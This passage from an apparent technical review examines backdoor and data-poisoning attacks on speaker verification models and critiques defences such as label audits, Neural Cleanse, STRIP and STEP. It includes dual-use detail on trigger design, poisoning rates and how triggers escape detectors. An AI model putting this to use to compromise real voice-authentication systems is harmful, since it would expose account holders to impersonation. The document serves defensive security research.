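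The second experiment shows what an attacker could achieve in the best case. Most enrolled speakers had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 to their closest match among nearly 6,000 training speakers. To find that match, the attacker would also need a recording of the customer before poisoning the data. An attacker who has that recording can clone the voice instead, which is much less work.

Among the most similar pairs, a similarity of 0.98 between two people's average embeddings is so high that one person may be in both collections under different names. If so, the attack on that pair would be close to an attack on ordinary identification, because the enrolled person would have a training label.

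### Can one trigger pass as anyone?

Two groups report much higher success against people whose voices the attacker has never heard. Zhao and colleagues use the attacker's own voice as the trigger. The version of their attack that adds a term to the loss succeeded 87.8% to 92.0% of the time on TIMIT and 74.8% to 87.4% on VoxCeleb1. The version that only replaces recordings, which is closer to a poison-only attack, succeeded 10.2% to 36.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of several recordings passed.

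In MASTERKEY, Guo and colleagues let the victim choose the training loss and change the trigger instead. They use a practice model to find the centre of many speakers' embeddings, then generate artificial speech whose embedding lies near it. The trigger therefore starts fairly close to every speaker, so training does not have to move it far in many directions at once. The trigger is also a single three-second recording, so the attacker does not have to try several in turn.

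The attacker needs a large share of the data, however. In the main experiments, the attacker has poisoned 15% of every speaker's audio in the data that the victim uses for fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues then enrolled 310 people who were not in that dataset and counted a similarity above 0.75 as a pass. They tested two kinds of fine-tuning, one that compares recordings with speakers' average embeddings and one that classifies speakers by name:

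| Network | Clean model | Poisoned, comparison loss | Poisoned, classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% |

Even when ECAPA-TDNN was trained without poisoned data, it accepted the trigger as 64.1% of the enrolled people, and poisoning added only 7 to 16 percentage points. Against that network, the trigger works mostly as an adversarial example. The clean D-Vector, ResNet-34 and AERT models never accepted the trigger, so its success against those networks clearly came from the poisoned data.

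The comparison with the clean model also matters at low poisoning rates. Guo and colleagues stress that three of four networks still had success rates above 40% when they poisoned only 1% of the audio. One of the three was VGG-M, whose success rate varied between 43% and 87.5% across the poisoning rates they tested. The low end is below the clean model's 52.2%, so it is no evidence of a backdoor. The success rate for D-Vector, the network with the most impressive result, dropped to 0% at poisoning rates below 9%, and also when the attacker had poisoned fewer than three quarters of the speakers.

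### Is a similarity of 0.75 a fair test?

Models differ in how similar their embeddings of two different speakers are, so engineers normally choose a separate threshold for each model. Guo and colleagues used 0.75 for every model, and some of their own figures suggest this was too lenient.

Let $u$ be the trigger's embedding and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ the embeddings of $K$ enrolled people, all scaled to length one. The trigger's average similarity to these people, $\bar s$, has an upper limit:

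$$\bar s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u\cdot v_k \;\le\; \Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\Big\| \approx \sqrt{\bar c}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average similarity between two different enrolled people, and the approximation holds when $K$ is large. A trigger can therefore closely match every enrolled person only if those people are also similar to one another.

In one of the fine-tuning tests, the trigger passed as all 921 enrolled people, with an average similarity of 0.92. By the formula, the average similarity between two different people in that system must have been at least $0.92^2$, or about 0.85. That is well above the 0.75 needed to pass, so many ordinary strangers might have passed too. Guo and colleagues do not report how often they did, and the exact share can't be calculated from this average, because a single recording usually matches less well than an average of several. The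 equal error rate doesn't give the share either, because its threshold may not be 0.75.

The formula allows a universal trigger in a system that works well. For a trigger to have an average similarity of 0.75 to enrolled people, their average similarity to each other needs to be only about 0.56, and a threshold of 0.75 could still distinguish most of them. Showing that MASTERKEY works in such a system would require repeating the experiment with a threshold set separately for each model, as Fortier and colleagues did for theirs.

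Some of the MASTERKEY models also performed worse in normal use. The equal error rate of ECAPA-TDNN rose from 5.56% to 9.63% with one loss function and to 12.4% with the other. The 5.56% rate before poisoning was already poor for a network that reaches 0.87% on the standard VoxCeleb1 test, although the test data were different.

The published comparison with the cluster attack is also unreliable. Guo and colleagues write that they reproduced the attack on TIMIT and LibriSpeech, but their results are identical to those Zhao and colleagues quote from the original paper for TIMIT and VoxCeleb. The figures look copied, and one pair seems to be listed under the wrong dataset.

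The trigger still worked when played through a loudspeaker. At distances of up to one metre, its success rate was mostly above 80%, and over a telephone connection it averaged more than 60%. For the telephone test, Guo and colleagues recorded the sound at the receiving end of the call and fed it to their own poisoned models, not to a bank's service.

### Verification research since 2025

Recent work on voice authentication often avoids the problem of unknown customers or has a different goal. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) studies a system whose training data include the users' own recordings, so the people to be impersonated are already in the training set. The attacker alters or replaces some of these recordings. The paper also describes a 2024 attack that interferes with a user's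 enrolment by playing ultrasound, so the attacker does not need access to the training data.

In *SyntheticPop*, Jamdar and Belman (2025) attacked VoicePop, a system that detects the small bursts of breath a live speaker makes into a microphone. They added artificial pops to fake recordings and poisoned 20% of the training data. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but it cut the system's accuracy from 69% to 14%. An owner would notice such a drop, which a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact would not cause.

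Poisoning can also make a system fail to recognise somebody, instead of letting that person pass as somebody else. *Ghost poisoning* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2026) poisons the model itself. It raised the equal error rate for one chosen person by a factor of 10 or 20 in three verification models, while accuracy for everyone else stayed largely the same.

Wang and colleagues write that speech security systems mostly use verification, with speakers who were not in the training data. Yet they mainly tested their 2026 detector on models with a fixed list of speakers or commands. Their one verification test used the cluster attack from 2020 and the small TIMIT dataset.

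### What the identification results mean for voice login

Cai and colleagues test their attack on closed-set identification, although they introduce it with a bank whose system rejects an outsider until the outsider uses a trigger. They say most backdoor studies of speaker recognition also use closed-set identification. The 97.0% average success rate that Xiong and colleagues report comes from the same setting. These results show that poisoned data can make a network treat any voice as Ana's, but they do not measure an outsider's chance of getting into Dana's account.

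An attacker who did not care whose account they entered would gain little from a trigger linked to Ana. Even if the trigger worked perfectly, the system would accept the attacker about as often as it would accept Ana claiming to be a random customer, and any other stranger's voice would do roughly as well. The backdoor becomes useful when the attacker wants one particular account and its owner happens to sound like Ana.

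The identification results apply much more directly to a company that trains its network on recordings of its own staff or customers. Those people then have training labels, so an attacker who can alter the recordings and labels can choose one of them as the target. A bank that takes a network trained on public data and retrains it on its customers' calls would give an attacker the same opportunity.

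## How can poisoned data or a backdoored model be detected and repaired?

A bank that trains a network on its customers' recordings gives an attacker a label to target, but it can also examine the data before training starts. It can then monitor training, inspect or repair the finished model, and test each recording a caller submits. A company that buys a finished model can only inspect or repair it and test callers' recordings.

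Most published results concern trained models and incoming recordings, and many are discouraging. Checking whether each voice matches its label before training looks more promising, but researchers have hardly tested it against backdoors.

### Does each voice match its label?

The quickest check is to count the recordings under each name, since relabelling enlarges the target's class. In the example with 250 speakers, the surplus under "Ana" should be obvious at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.6%, it might look normal if some speakers already have more recordings than others.

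A better check uses a speaker model that someone else trained on separate, trusted data. The auditor uses this model to compute an embedding for every recording and tests whether it matches the person named in the label. The model wasn't trained on the poisoned labels, so it hasn't learned to link the trigger to a speaker. If a recording of Ben with an added click is labelled "Ana", its embedding still matches Ben's voice and not Ana's.

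Suppose the auditing model wrongly accepts 0.87% of mismatched voices and wrongly rejects 0.87% of matching ones, which is the equal error rate of ECAPA-TDNN on the standard VoxCeleb1 test. Suppose also that the auditor has a reliable reference recording of each of the 250 speakers. For the 25,000 recordings in the example, the audit would give roughly these results:

| | 5% poisoned | 0.6% poisoned |
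|---|---|---|
| Relabelled recordings | 1,245 | 149 |
| Relabelled recordings flagged | 1,234 | 148 |
| Relabelled recordings missed | 11 | 1 |
| Correct recordings flagged by mistake | 207 | 216 |

At the lower rate, most of the flags are false alarms. But they are spread over 250 names, with less than one per name on average, while the 148 correct flags are all under "Ana". An auditor who counts flags per name would therefore find the attack.

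Real false alarms are spread less evenly across speakers. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CEC*, added one mislabelled recording for every 20 correct ones to a set of 2,000 VoxCeleb2 speakers, and their method found 99.5% of the mislabelled recordings. When they listened to correctly labelled recordings that the method had flagged, they heard crying, laughing, screaming and whispering. A speaker whose voice varies a lot, such as an actor who does impressions in interviews, could therefore collect a dozen flags without any attack.

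Honest labelling mistakes also produce flags. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2.6% of VoxCeleb2's labels are wrong, and their own results agree with it. At that rate, the 124,459 segments used by Fortier and colleagues would include about 3,200 honest mistakes, three times the 1,062 poisoned segments in their single-target attack. The distribution would again distinguish the two, because the honest mistakes would average about one for every two speakers, while the poisoned segments are all labelled with the same name.

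An auditor without reference recordings can compare the recordings under each name with one another. In a normal class, every pair of recordings comes from the same person. At a 5% poisoning rate, Ana's class holds 100 recordings of her and about five from each of 249 other people, so the share of same-voice pairs is about

$$\left(\frac{100}{1345}\right)^2 + 249\left(\frac{5}{1345}\right)^2 \approx 0.009$$

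Fewer than one pair in a hundred would match. At 0.6% the share is still only about 16%.

The audit would miss clean-label poisoning, in which the voice and the label agree. It could also do worse than in the table if the trigger heavily distorts the speech. However, it would miss a distorted recording of Ben only if the distortion made him sound like Ana, which should be rare.

### Why the auditing model should be independent

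Research on mislabelled speech shows that software can compare voices with labels on a large scale. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistency Ranking-based Noisy Label Detection for High-quality Data*, deliberately corrupted VoxCeleb2 and trained speaker models on the result. One of their methods ranks each recording by its distance from the average embedding $c_p$ of its labelled speaker $p$:

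$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x),\, c_p\big)$$

The other method ranks recordings by how little confidence the model has in their labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, 90% to 95% of the flagged recordings were mislabelled in 14 of 16 tests. The models were mediocre at verification, with equal error rates of 7% to 10% even when trained on clean data, so an audit does not need the best available network. But Yuan and colleagues gave the methods the true share of wrong labels, which an auditor would have to estimate.

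Fang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training for Speaker Verification against Noisy Labels*, train a model for several epochs, keep the recordings whose labels agree with its predictions, and repeat. *Simple Attention Module based Speaker Verification with Iterative noisy label detection* (2021) describes a similar loop, which removes recordings that sound too unlike the same speaker's other videos. These methods work for ordinary mistakes because a network tends to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. They have a weakness against backdoors because the model that checks the labels has been trained on them.

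A trigger can reverse this order, because networks usually learn triggers within a few epochs. From then on, the model identifies a triggered recording of Ben as "Ana", which matches the recording's false label, so the audit doesn't flag it. Shen and colleagues' method removes a recording only after the model has disagreed with its label for more than 25 epochs in a row, or more than 95 in total. By then, the model would probably have learned most triggers.

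The method might still stop a trigger that is hard to learn. After the first six to ten epochs, Shen and colleagues stop using recordings whose labels differ from the model's predictions, which could remove the poisoned recordings before the model learns the backdoor. None of these four papers tests a trigger.

An experiment on voice accounts also suggests that a model trained on bad labels is poorly suited to detecting them. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, study an attacker who adds recordings of their own voice to a user's, without a trigger. In plots of the voice recognition system's embeddings, they could not tell the attacker's recordings from the user's, as one would expect if the system had learned to treat both voices as the same person. They then trained a second network, Guardian, on examples of poisoned and normal accounts.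 It distinguished about 95% of attacked accounts from normal ones, compared with about 60% for existing methods. An independent speaker model would avoid part of the problem, because it would never have learned that the two voices belong together.

### Can training itself expose the poison?

Anti-Backdoor Learning, a 2021 method by Li, Koren and colleagues, uses the fast learning that defeats the label filters. It assumes the owner has only the poisoned dataset, and it works in three steps.

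In the first step, the owner trains the model for a while with a changed loss. If $L$ is the ordinary loss on one example and $\gamma$ is a small positive number, the new loss is

$$L' = \operatorname{sign}(L-\gamma)\cdot L$$

While $L$ is above $\gamma$, training reduces it as usual. Once $L$ falls below $\gamma$, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. The loss on normal examples therefore tends to stay near $\gamma$, while the loss on poisoned examples, which the model learns much more easily, tends to stay lower.

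In the second step, the owner sets aside the examples with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the data. In the third, the owner continues training as usual on the rest but raises the loss on the examples set aside, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. Because all the poisoned examples share the trigger, unlearning the link on a few of them should weaken it for all of them.

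In the example with 25,000 recordings, the owner would set aside 250. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 1,250 recordings are poisoned, so all 250 could be poisoned. At 0.6%, only 150 are poisoned, so at least 100 of those set aside would be normal, and the model would unlearn their correct names. If a speaker always used the same distinctive microphone, their recordings might be among the easiest to learn and the first to be wrongly unlearned.

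The small model with Ben and Ana suggests that training on triggered recordings with their true labels unlearns a trigger faster than raising the loss on the false labels. Ben's voice gives him a lead of 5 points, and the trained trigger adds $w=10$ points for Ana. Raising the loss on a triggered recording of Ben falsely labelled "Ana" lowers $w$ with a gradient of only 0.007 at first, because the model gives "Ana" a probability close to 1. Training on the same recording with the true label "Ben" lowers $w$ with a gradient of 0.993, about 150 times as large. An owner who has found the relabelled recordings in a voice audit could therefore correct their labels and leave the trigger in, which would train the model to ignore the trigger when it identifies a speaker. Deleting the recordings and retraining from scratch is simpler but doesn't include this training.

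*FLARE* (2024) notes that many methods for cleaning a dataset assume that triggers are easier to learn than normal features. Its method trains a model on the suspect data, collects abnormal activity from all the hidden layers, and looks for the combination of measurements that best splits the dataset into two clusters, one of them poisoned. FLARE worked against 22 attacks on image datasets, including all-to-all attacks, which keep the classes about the same size and so can't be detected by counting the examples in each class. Because it doesn't assume that triggers are learned quickly, it might suit subtle speech triggers, but it has no published test on speaker models.

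### Can a search of the finished model find the target?

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, needs the model and some clean recordings but not the training data. For each speaker $k$ in turn, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model answer "$k$" to any recording. It replaces part of the input with a pattern $p$, and a mask $m$ determines where and how strongly:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p,\; k\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

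The first term is small when the changed recordings $x_i$ get the answer $k$, and the second penalises a large mask. If one speaker is the target of a backdoor, the search can find something like the trigger, and this speaker's mask should be much smaller than the others. The anomaly index measures how unusual each mask size $s_k$ is:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

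MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the mask sizes from their median. If the median size is 100 and the MAD is 10, a speaker with a mask of size 65 has an index of 2.36. An index above 2 counts as suspicious.

When Xiong and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a model with their phase-filter backdoor, the target speaker's anomaly index was 1.71. Several non-target speakers had similar or higher values, so lowering the threshold would not have singled out the target. Neural Cleanse probably failed because it looks for a pattern that replaces part of the input, while a phase filter delays some frequencies of whatever the person says, and no single pattern has that effect on every recording.

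Even a Neural Cleanse anomaly index above 2 would be weak evidence of a backdoor in a model with 251 speakers. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, this rule would wrongly flag about 2.3% of them as too small, or nearly six speakers. Neural Cleanse comes from image research, where models often have only ten classes. Models with many speakers would need a higher threshold, which would make subtle backdoors even harder to find.

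### Does further training or pruning remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning continues training the finished model on a small set of clean recordings, in the hope of removing the backdoor. This would fail in the small model with Ben and Ana, because clean recordings don't change the trigger's weight. In a real network, voices and triggers share weights, so fine-tuning may damage the backdoor as a side effect.

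Fine-tuning on clean data did not make the backdoored models safe to use in either of two experiments. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored ECAPA-TDNN on 5% of the clean training data for 50 epochs. The attack success rate hardly changed on either dataset, although benign accuracy on VoxCeleb1 gradually improved. Cai and colleagues tested fine-tuning against their two modulation attacks, using 10% of the clean data for 20 epochs. The attack success rate fell but stayed above 55%, while random guessing would name the target less than 1% of the time. The triggers, the amount of clean data and perhaps the size of the training steps all differed, so it is unclear why fine-tuning worked better in the second experiment.

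To prune a backdoored model, its owner feeds in clean recordings, measures each neuron's average activity, and deletes the least active neurons. This assumes that some neurons respond mainly to the trigger and are almost idle otherwise. For the phase filter, light pruning preserved benign accuracy but left the backdoor largely intact, and heavier pruning weakened both. For the modulation attacks, attack success and benign accuracy fell by nearly equal amounts. Cai and colleagues attribute this to triggers that affect the whole recording, so the same neurons probably process both the trigger and the voice.

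An owner who still has the training data can remove or relabel the suspicious recordings and train a new model, so they don't need to rely on fine-tuning or pruning. Those repairs are mainly for people who received only the finished model and cannot afford to replace it.

### Can a system recognise a triggered recording?

STRIP, another method from 2019, tests each recording as it arrives. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, explain the procedure. The system makes $N$ copies of the recording, mixes each with a different sound, and gets the model's probabilities for every copy. It then calculates the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is:

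$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{n,k}\log_2 p_{n,k}\right)$$

Here $p_{n,k}$ is the probability of speaker $k$ for copy $n$. A copy's entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one speaker, and one bit if it splits the probability evenly between two. Mixing Ben's voice with other people's should spread the probability across several speakers, but a strong trigger can keep it concentrated on Ana. The system therefore rejects recordings whose entropy falls below a threshold set on clean recordings.

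STRIP failed to detect the modulation attacks. Cai and colleagues found that clean and triggered recordings had almost the same distribution of entropies. Wang and colleagues' comparison in *STEP* shows that the result depends strongly on the trigger. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered recording a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

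| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Ultrasound | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% |
| Raised pitch with an inserted sound | 91.61% | 97.34% |
| Musical effects | 88.42% | 94.96% |
| Emotional tone | 76.56% | 97.65% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 95.67% |
| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% |

STRIP was nearly perfect for added sounds and much worse for triggers that change the speech itself. Wang and colleagues' own detector, STEP, adds the distortions described earlier to the mixing test. It needs only the speaker's name from the model, not the probabilities. For each recording, it counts how often the name changes across 15 mixtures and 11 distorted copies, and compares the pattern with that of clean recordings. The two tests complement each other. For an emotional-tone trigger, the mixing test alone scored 56.6% and the distortion test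 alone 94.4%. For a fixed tone, the scores were 99.8% and 89.5%.

Three other detectors from image research scored no better than chance on average. One of them amplifies the input and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It failed because the speaker model first adjusted every recording to the same level, which cancelled the amplification. On a verification system without this adjustment, the same detector scored above 98%, and STEP scored 99.8%.

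STEP's average equal error rate of 4.54% would still be high for a busy service. If 100 of 100,000 recordings contained a trigger, STEP would flag about 95 of them, but also about 4,500 clean ones, so only one alarm in fifty would be real. A bank could respond to an alarm by asking for another form of identification, but it couldn't treat each one as an attempted fraud.

### Filtering the input

Instead of rejecting a suspicious recording, a system can try to clean it. Xiong and colleagues tested four kinds of processing on recordings with their phase trigger. Small random changes to the phase, and random filters of the same type as the trigger, left both benign accuracy and attack success almost unchanged. Removing the high frequencies made the ECAPA-TDNN model almost useless for normal speech without stopping the attack:

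| Processing | Network | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ECAPA-TDNN | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Sampling rate halved | ECAPA-TDNN | 10.3% | 91.8% |
| Low-pass filter | ECAPA-TDNN | 13.6% | 98.9% |
| None | RawNet3 | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| Low-pass filter | RawNet3 | 94.1% | 98.2% |

The low-pass filter results are surprising because the filter removes the frequencies at which the trigger is strongest. One possible explanation is that ECAPA-TDNN classifies almost any filtered recording as the target speaker, with or without the trigger. Xiong and colleagues don't report how it classifies filtered normal recordings, so their test can't rule this out. But RawNet3 still identified 94.1% of filtered normal recordings correctly, so this can't explain its result, and some of the trigger must have survived the filter in its case.

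The filter might be more useful for detecting triggered recordings than for disabling the trigger. For ECAPA-TDNN, filtering changed the model's answer for most normal recordings but seldom for triggered ones, so a system could flag any recording whose answer stays the same after filtering. An owner could also filter the recordings before training. This should preserve more accuracy, because the model would learn from muffled speech, and would remove part of the trigger from the poisoned files. Xiong and colleagues tested filtering only on a model that had already learned the trigger from unfiltered speech.

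SpeechGuard detects triggered recordings and then tries to remove the trigger. Its detector improves STRIP by mixing in sounds at a fixed level relative to the speech. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean recordings, it missed between 0% and 10% of triggered ones. A second network then produces a mask that silences the parts of the spectrogram predicted to contain the trigger. This reduced attack success from at least 98% to less than 10% in every test, and the model correctly recognized 61% to 95% of the cleaned recordings. Xin and Lv wrote the paper for a 2024 conference, and a 2025 survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, describes it, but it did not appear online until July 2026.

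Those tests used spoken commands and three added sounds. One trigger, described as ultrasonic and inaudible, had a frequency of 6,000 hertz, which is well within human hearing. Masking works best when the trigger and the speech occupy different parts of the spectrogram. It would be much less suitable for a change of speed, which alters the whole recording, or for a phase trigger, because SpeechGuard rebuilds the sound with the phase of the suspicious recording. Training the second network also requires a clean version of each triggered recording, which a defender who has just caught an unknown caller does not have.

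### How much do the defence tests prove?

Xiong et al. and Cai et al. tested defences to show that their attacks survive them, so they had little reason to make each defence work as well as it could. Apart from simple input processing, the defences they used (fine-tuning, pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP) were introduced between 2017 and 2019. Cai et al. acknowledge that many newer methods also deserve testing.

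The papers also don't show that the defences work on speaker models at all. Running each defence with the same settings on a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a fixed tone, could have tested this. If Neural Cleanse failed there too, its failure on the phase filter would be little evidence that the filter itself is hard to detect.

More importantly, neither paper tests an audit that checks whether the voice in each recording matches its label. Both assume that the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model, so the victim has every poisoned file and its false label. Yet the defences in both papers are designed mainly for somebody who has only the finished model. Cai and colleagues admit that users might notice the mismatch between recordings and labels, and they respond with a clean-label version of their attack, which keeps the true labels but succeeds less often. An audit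 that forced attackers to use true labels would therefore be of some use.

Defenders' tests can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, four times the share in the phase and modulation experiments. That much poison may make the model's response to the trigger steadier and the backdoor easier to detect. Their seven triggers did not include a phase filter, a change of speed or slow modulation.

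In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues designed a voice authentication defence to detect one known trigger, a raised pitch with an inserted high sound. Their detector measures pitch, high-frequency energy and the energy around the inserted sound's frequencies, then combines the results for all of a user's recordings. A second network, trained on labelled examples of triggered and poisoned accounts, then checks the accounts again. They report that attack success falls from at least 95% to between 4% and 15%. However, a different trigger would not produce the same signs.

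The reported "attack success" is also hard to interpret. It seems to be the share of triggered accounts that the system missed, not the share of recordings that passed as the target. The 11.11% reported for VoxCeleb would then mean that the system missed one triggered account in nine, but the same table gives a recall of 96% for these accounts, so it missed only 4%. The figures for rival defences, about 45% after fine-tuning and 65% after pruning, appear to come from earlier work on spoken commands, so they are not a fair comparison.

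More relevant defences may exist. The 2025 survey mentions one for voiceprint models that combines speech enhancement with pruning, and another that filters suspicious samples out of the dataset before training. A useful comparison would test both alongside Anti-Backdoor Learning and an independent voice audit on the same poisoned speaker data, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5% and both simple and subtle triggers.

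### Controls on bought and crowdsourced speech

A company can make an audit much more effective by keeping a record of who supplied each sound file, who labelled it and when it arrived. Yuan and colleagues suggest using detected label errors to identify dishonest labellers on crowdsourcing platforms. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 2,500 of the 25,000 recordings in the example, and one of them relabels 149 as Ana. The audit would flag about 168 of that supplier's recordings and about 22 from each of the others. The company could then reject everything from that supplier, including the poisoned recordings that the audit missed.

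Reference recordings should come from a separate source. An employer can record its own staff in person and compare the supplier's files with those recordings. For crowdsourced speech, the platform can ask each contributor to read a few random sentences when they open an account, then compare later uploads with those recordings. Comparing voices across accounts would also help it find one person posing as several contributors. These checks don't stop contributors from adding a trigger to their own correctly labelled recordings, so the platform should also limit how much each person can contribute.

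Someone can tamper with recordings after a trustworthy person has made them. Li, Baird and Lin describe an attacker who intercepts a new user's recordings on the way to the server and replaces half of them. A digital signature made on the user's device would reveal the replacement, as long as the attacker doesn't control the device. The hashes that dataset maintainers publish similarly reveal changes to downloaded files. If a company sends recordings to a contractor for cutting or cleaning, it should keep the originals and compare the returned labels with its own list, which would expose relabelling without any analysis of the sound.

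Outsourced training is harder to control because the contractor can poison a private copy of the data and return only the model. A company could ask for the exact training files and settings, then pay somebody else to repeat the training. If the two models behaved differently on the same recordings, that would be a reason to investigate, though ordinary training runs also differ. To see the backdoor itself, the company would need a triggered recording. For a system that guards bank accounts, training the final model in-house on audited data is safer.
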